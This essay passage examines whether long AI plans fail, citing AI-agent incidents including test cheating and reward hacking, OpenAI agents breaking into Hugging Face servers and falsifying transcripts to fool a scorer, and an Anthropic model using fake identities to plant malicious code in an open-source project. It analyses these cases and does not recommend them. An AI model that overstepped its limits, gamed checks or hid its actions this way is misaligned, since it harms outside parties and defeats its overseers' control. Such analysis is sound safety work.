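The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a test that is closer to a dangerous plan, in which AI agents carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The agents completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. If all the steps were equally hard and agents could not recover from a failed step, the success rate per step would have risen from 96.3 to 98.4 percent. With only ten runs, the true completion rate in May could be anywhere from about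 26 to 88 percent. Still, agents can clearly complete a simulated attack of this length. They were told to attack, so the result doesn't show whether they would choose to, though some models have taken harmful actions in tests without being asked to.

### Opponents and first attempts

A takeover differs from these tests in ways that mostly make it harder. Ord lists some limits of METR's original tasks, including that a program could score all of them, that they involved no interaction with other agents, and that resources were plentiful. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an automatic test. The November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue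 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI models also do worse on ordinary office work than on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart does, and slower growth. A takeover would require a great deal of judgement about people and institutions, so these weaker results are probably a better guide than the benchmarks to how well an AI could carry one out.

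Opponents also make repairs less valuable. Suppose each repaired mistake in the 100-step plan still has a 30 percent chance of alerting someone who then stops the plan. The chance of success falls from 90 to 69 percent. A security team that has seen one attempt will also probably close the route that attempt used.

The planner also can't rehearse a whole takeover. AISI can reset its network after every run, so an agent with a 30 percent success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. A system that tries to take over and fails may not get a second try. It could practise some parts, such as breaking into a company or deceiving an official, many times against different targets, and a failure against one needn't alert the others. But it couldn't practise the parts that happen only once, such as keeping control after people everywhere have noticed.

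Dividing the work among copies doesn't solve this either. MAKER completed its million moves in the Tower of Hanoi because each move had a right answer that most samples agreed on. There is no similar check on whether a general will believe a forged order.

These success rates weaken the claim that long plans fail simply because they are long, especially where a system can check each step and try again. The case for failure has to rest on the steps that a system can't check and retry. It would still be a mistake to turn any of these rates into a probability of takeover.

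### Plans that people carry out

A system might only write plans and leave people to carry them out. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah argued that this raises the level of intelligence at which AI could cause extinction, because the plan would have to be complicated enough that the people executing it didn't realise what it would lead to. This makes a dangerous plan harder to find and adds ways for it to fail. If a plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing the danger and stopping it, there is an 8 percent chance that nobody does. But if each person sees only a fragment and that individual chance is 0.1 percent, the chance that nobody stops the plan rises to 95 percent.

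Yudkowsky thought that having people execute the plans was not a significant improvement. He argued that plans too weak to do any large harm are also too weak to save the world, which would make the system useless. His example of a powerful plan was megabytes of instructions for tiny machines that put trillions of atoms in place. No person could check what all those instructions would do, so the complexity of such a plan would make its harm harder to discover.

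Shah and Yudkowsky had also meant different things by the statement that the plan itself is dangerous. Shah had taken it to mean that any workable plan for building such machines is dangerous whoever writes it, which he thought was obviously false if the author has good motives. He later realised Yudkowsky meant that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence would have chosen one that convinces its readers and kills them anyway.

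This can happen without any separate aim to deceive. If a plan works only when people approve it, a planner that predicts their reactions will give alarming plans a low score. The plans that remain look good to people, whether or not they are good. The argument assumes that the planner can predict what its readers will notice, and that its scoring favours a harmful plan. A planner with good motives could write an equally powerful plan that was safe to follow. Nate Soares of MIRI, who took part in the discussion, agreed that a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal, while leaving people able to correct it, would solve most of the problem. He thought the hard part was getting a powerful system to aim at that.

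People who carry out a plan also fix problems they find in it. An engineer who finds a poisonous by-product in the design of a medicine factory will probably change the process, because she is working towards the plan's stated purpose. If the intended harm depended on that by-product, her change also prevents the harm. A harmful plan that people carry out therefore has to look convincing when they first read it and still cause harm after they have corrected it.

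## Dangerous plans that AI systems have produced

No published case seems to show an AI system carrying out a plan that would have caused a catastrophe, so none of the plans described here is dangerous in the strict sense. But during tests, several systems have chosen harmful plans that nobody asked for, and these plans are the most direct evidence available on the complexity objection. Some probably took only a few commands, but one took thousands of actions and ended in a break-in at another company.

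### Short cheats on long tasks

The short plans are mostly reward hacks, which earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

METR ran into the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these runs:

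| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but they are still informative about planning. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which implies that the model tried to cheat in every run of those tasks. This fits the short-plan reply quite well. An honest solution to a 40-hour task requires a lot of correct work, whereas a cheat may only require a way to see the answer. The model could also have attempted the tasks honestly, but those attempts would often have been less likely to pass. The only harm was a false test result.

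Earlier models did this too, though the evidence is second-hand. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news item, puts GPT-5.4's time horizon at 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of a METR report, reports that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

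OpenAI found similar cheats when it reviewed the training of its own models. One agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It found a flaw in the set-up that gave it access to the original and copied the answer. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

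Training rewarded both agents, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one training run. The probability of generating a harmful step can therefore rise a lot during training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

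OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate all the agents from one another, but on July 8 some of them discovered that they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

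Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, such as replacing the target program with an easier one or altering their own transcripts. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

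The premise that simpler harmless plans score well enough therefore needs a qualification, because the planner must also expect them to score well. The agents could have used a short cheat that would have got the highest possible score and hurt nobody outside OpenAI. They passed it over because one false belief about the scorer led them to predict that it would fail, which was enough to make an elaborate, harmful plan look better to them.

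On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to get data from the company's servers, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own code on them. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

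Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Not all of them had to succeed for the attack to work, because the agents could retry, take other routes and build on what others had found. If all 17,000 had been necessary steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would have been about one in 24 million.

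No agent started with a plan of 17,000 steps, and when the message board began, the agents weren't planning to attack Hugging Face. The attack had perhaps five main stages: reaching the internet, finding credentials, reading data from the servers, running code on them and spreading to other systems. Success at one stage made the next worth trying. In this way, replanning can produce a plan that the generator would almost never have proposed as a whole.

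The agents also shared their discoveries, so a step that one agent found was soon available to hundreds. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, but only a few made the crucial discoveries. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that received them passed work on to others. The formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, fits such a group poorly because the agents didn't each start from scratch. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with far more time.

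OpenAI had not asked for any of this. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and at least one declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Many of the agents had no honest way to pass. No OpenAI model has produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In the satisficer's formula, d/(g + d), the chance g of finding a harmless plan that passes was close to zero for these agents, unless they counted the computed flag. They could have given up, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any of the tasks. The models were also more likely to join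 the message board if they had more time to reason.

The break-in worked, but the agents found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer, so their plan for passing the test failed. This gives the premise about failure some support, though the plan failed because the agents were wrong about the scorer and about what they could learn from Hugging Face, not because it had too many steps. They had also already done the harm by the time the plan failed.

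Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of their own scores. Several volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own runs, to get information for the others. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them in tests. In every case where the investigators found a reason, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

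The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it made mistakes and often took the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The percentages are therefore rough, but OpenAI's own report confirms the main events.

### An attempt on an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar case from later that month, in an evaluation where agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in a combined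 44 runs.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

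The plan included research, several false identities and a cover-up, and its purpose was to solve one exercise. AISI had told the agents to attack a network, but had not told them to attack this project or anyone connected with it. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, but set no explicit limits on how they could use that access.

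A simpler route existed in some runs but not in others. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. In August, AISI also couldn't tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its world model predicted no harm to a real person, so we can conclude less about what it would do if it knew the harm was real.

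A second testing organisation reported further cases at the same time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that models from both companies tried to compromise outside systems in July and sometimes succeeded.

The cases vary far more in length than in purpose:

| Case | Did anyone request the harmful plan? | Rough length | Score it served | Simpler harmless route |
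|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the hidden library | No | Probably a few dozen commands at most | Reward for one training task | Honest work, less likely to succeed |
| Taking over a machine to change a post's time | No | Probably a few dozen commands at most | Reward for one training task | None within the site |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheats in METR's tests | No | Probably short | Passing a software task | An honest attempt |
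| Hugging Face attack | No, and the instructions ruled it out | Over 17,000 recorded events in about five stages | Passing ExploitGym | Submitting the computed flag, which the agents expected to fail |
| Attempt on the open-source project | No, though the limits on internet use were unclear | Several stages over at most four days | Solving one security challenge | The intended solution, which some agents thought impossible |

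### Scoring pressure and unusual settings

OpenAI and AISI both stress that the conditions in these cases were unusual, although one can read the cases as showing that ordinary pressure to score well is enough to produce elaborate harmful plans. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Both organisations had also switched off filters that normally block hacking. The programmer and blogger Willison finds AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" given the disabled filters and the open internet.

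Filters block dangerous actions, so their absence helps explain why the plans went ahead, but it doesn't explain why the models came up with them. The tasks seem more important. An agent that has just been told to break into one system is much more likely to propose breaking into another than an agent that sells furniture. This makes the ExploitGym and AISI cases weaker evidence about planners given ordinary tasks.

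Ordinary tasks have produced the beginnings of dangerous plans. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break into the system for installing software to get internet access. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note in the same system for any other agent that might have it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, which became the first message board. Neither task was about hacking, and neither was meant to be impossible. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every task has a proper solution. People will surely also give AI assistants some tasks that can't be done as asked.

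If complexity means the number of steps, the premise that search rarely produces complex plans therefore looks wrong for capable agents on hard tasks. The premise is also weaker than one might have hoped for plans that depend on knowledge the agent lacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited security flaws that nobody knew about when the tests began. They looked for these flaws and adjusted their plans when they found them.

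The cases are weaker evidence about whether dangerous plans are complex, because none of the plans was dangerous enough. The agents pursued several of the means that instrumental convergence predicts, including wider access and protection against detection, but they seem to have done so only to pass a test. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

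The agents were trying to pass a single task, and their runs lasted days. Taking control of the world would probably have been no use to them, just as it was no use to the furniture shop's planner when only one day's sales figure counted. We would expect to see no takeover plans here even if they were easy to find, so their absence doesn't show that they were too complex for the agents. Agents that had to protect a score for years would provide a better test, but nobody should run that test on the open internet.

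### Rates in tests and rates in use

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

A much larger simulation suggests the opposite. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. In one flagged case, Astra used a credential it had extracted to read messages on the workplace chat service Slack. In another, it altered a script to get past a safeguard. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall to violate restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

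The two tests count different things, so both results can be right, and how two models compare in one setting may not predict how they compare in another. The setting also affects a single model's rate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it comes from hacking tasks. Even a low rate can produce many incidents over enough tasks. In the larger simulation, Astra received a serious flag in about one task in 1,600, which would mean about 630 serious flags in a million tasks.

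The counts of agents and runs are also unsuitable for estimating a rate. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so in some respects they are closer to one observation than to 700. In AISI's evaluation, too, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks those developers' agents completed and how many incidents nobody noticed.

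The number of incidents that go unnoticed may change as models improve. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR said it could become *more* concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.
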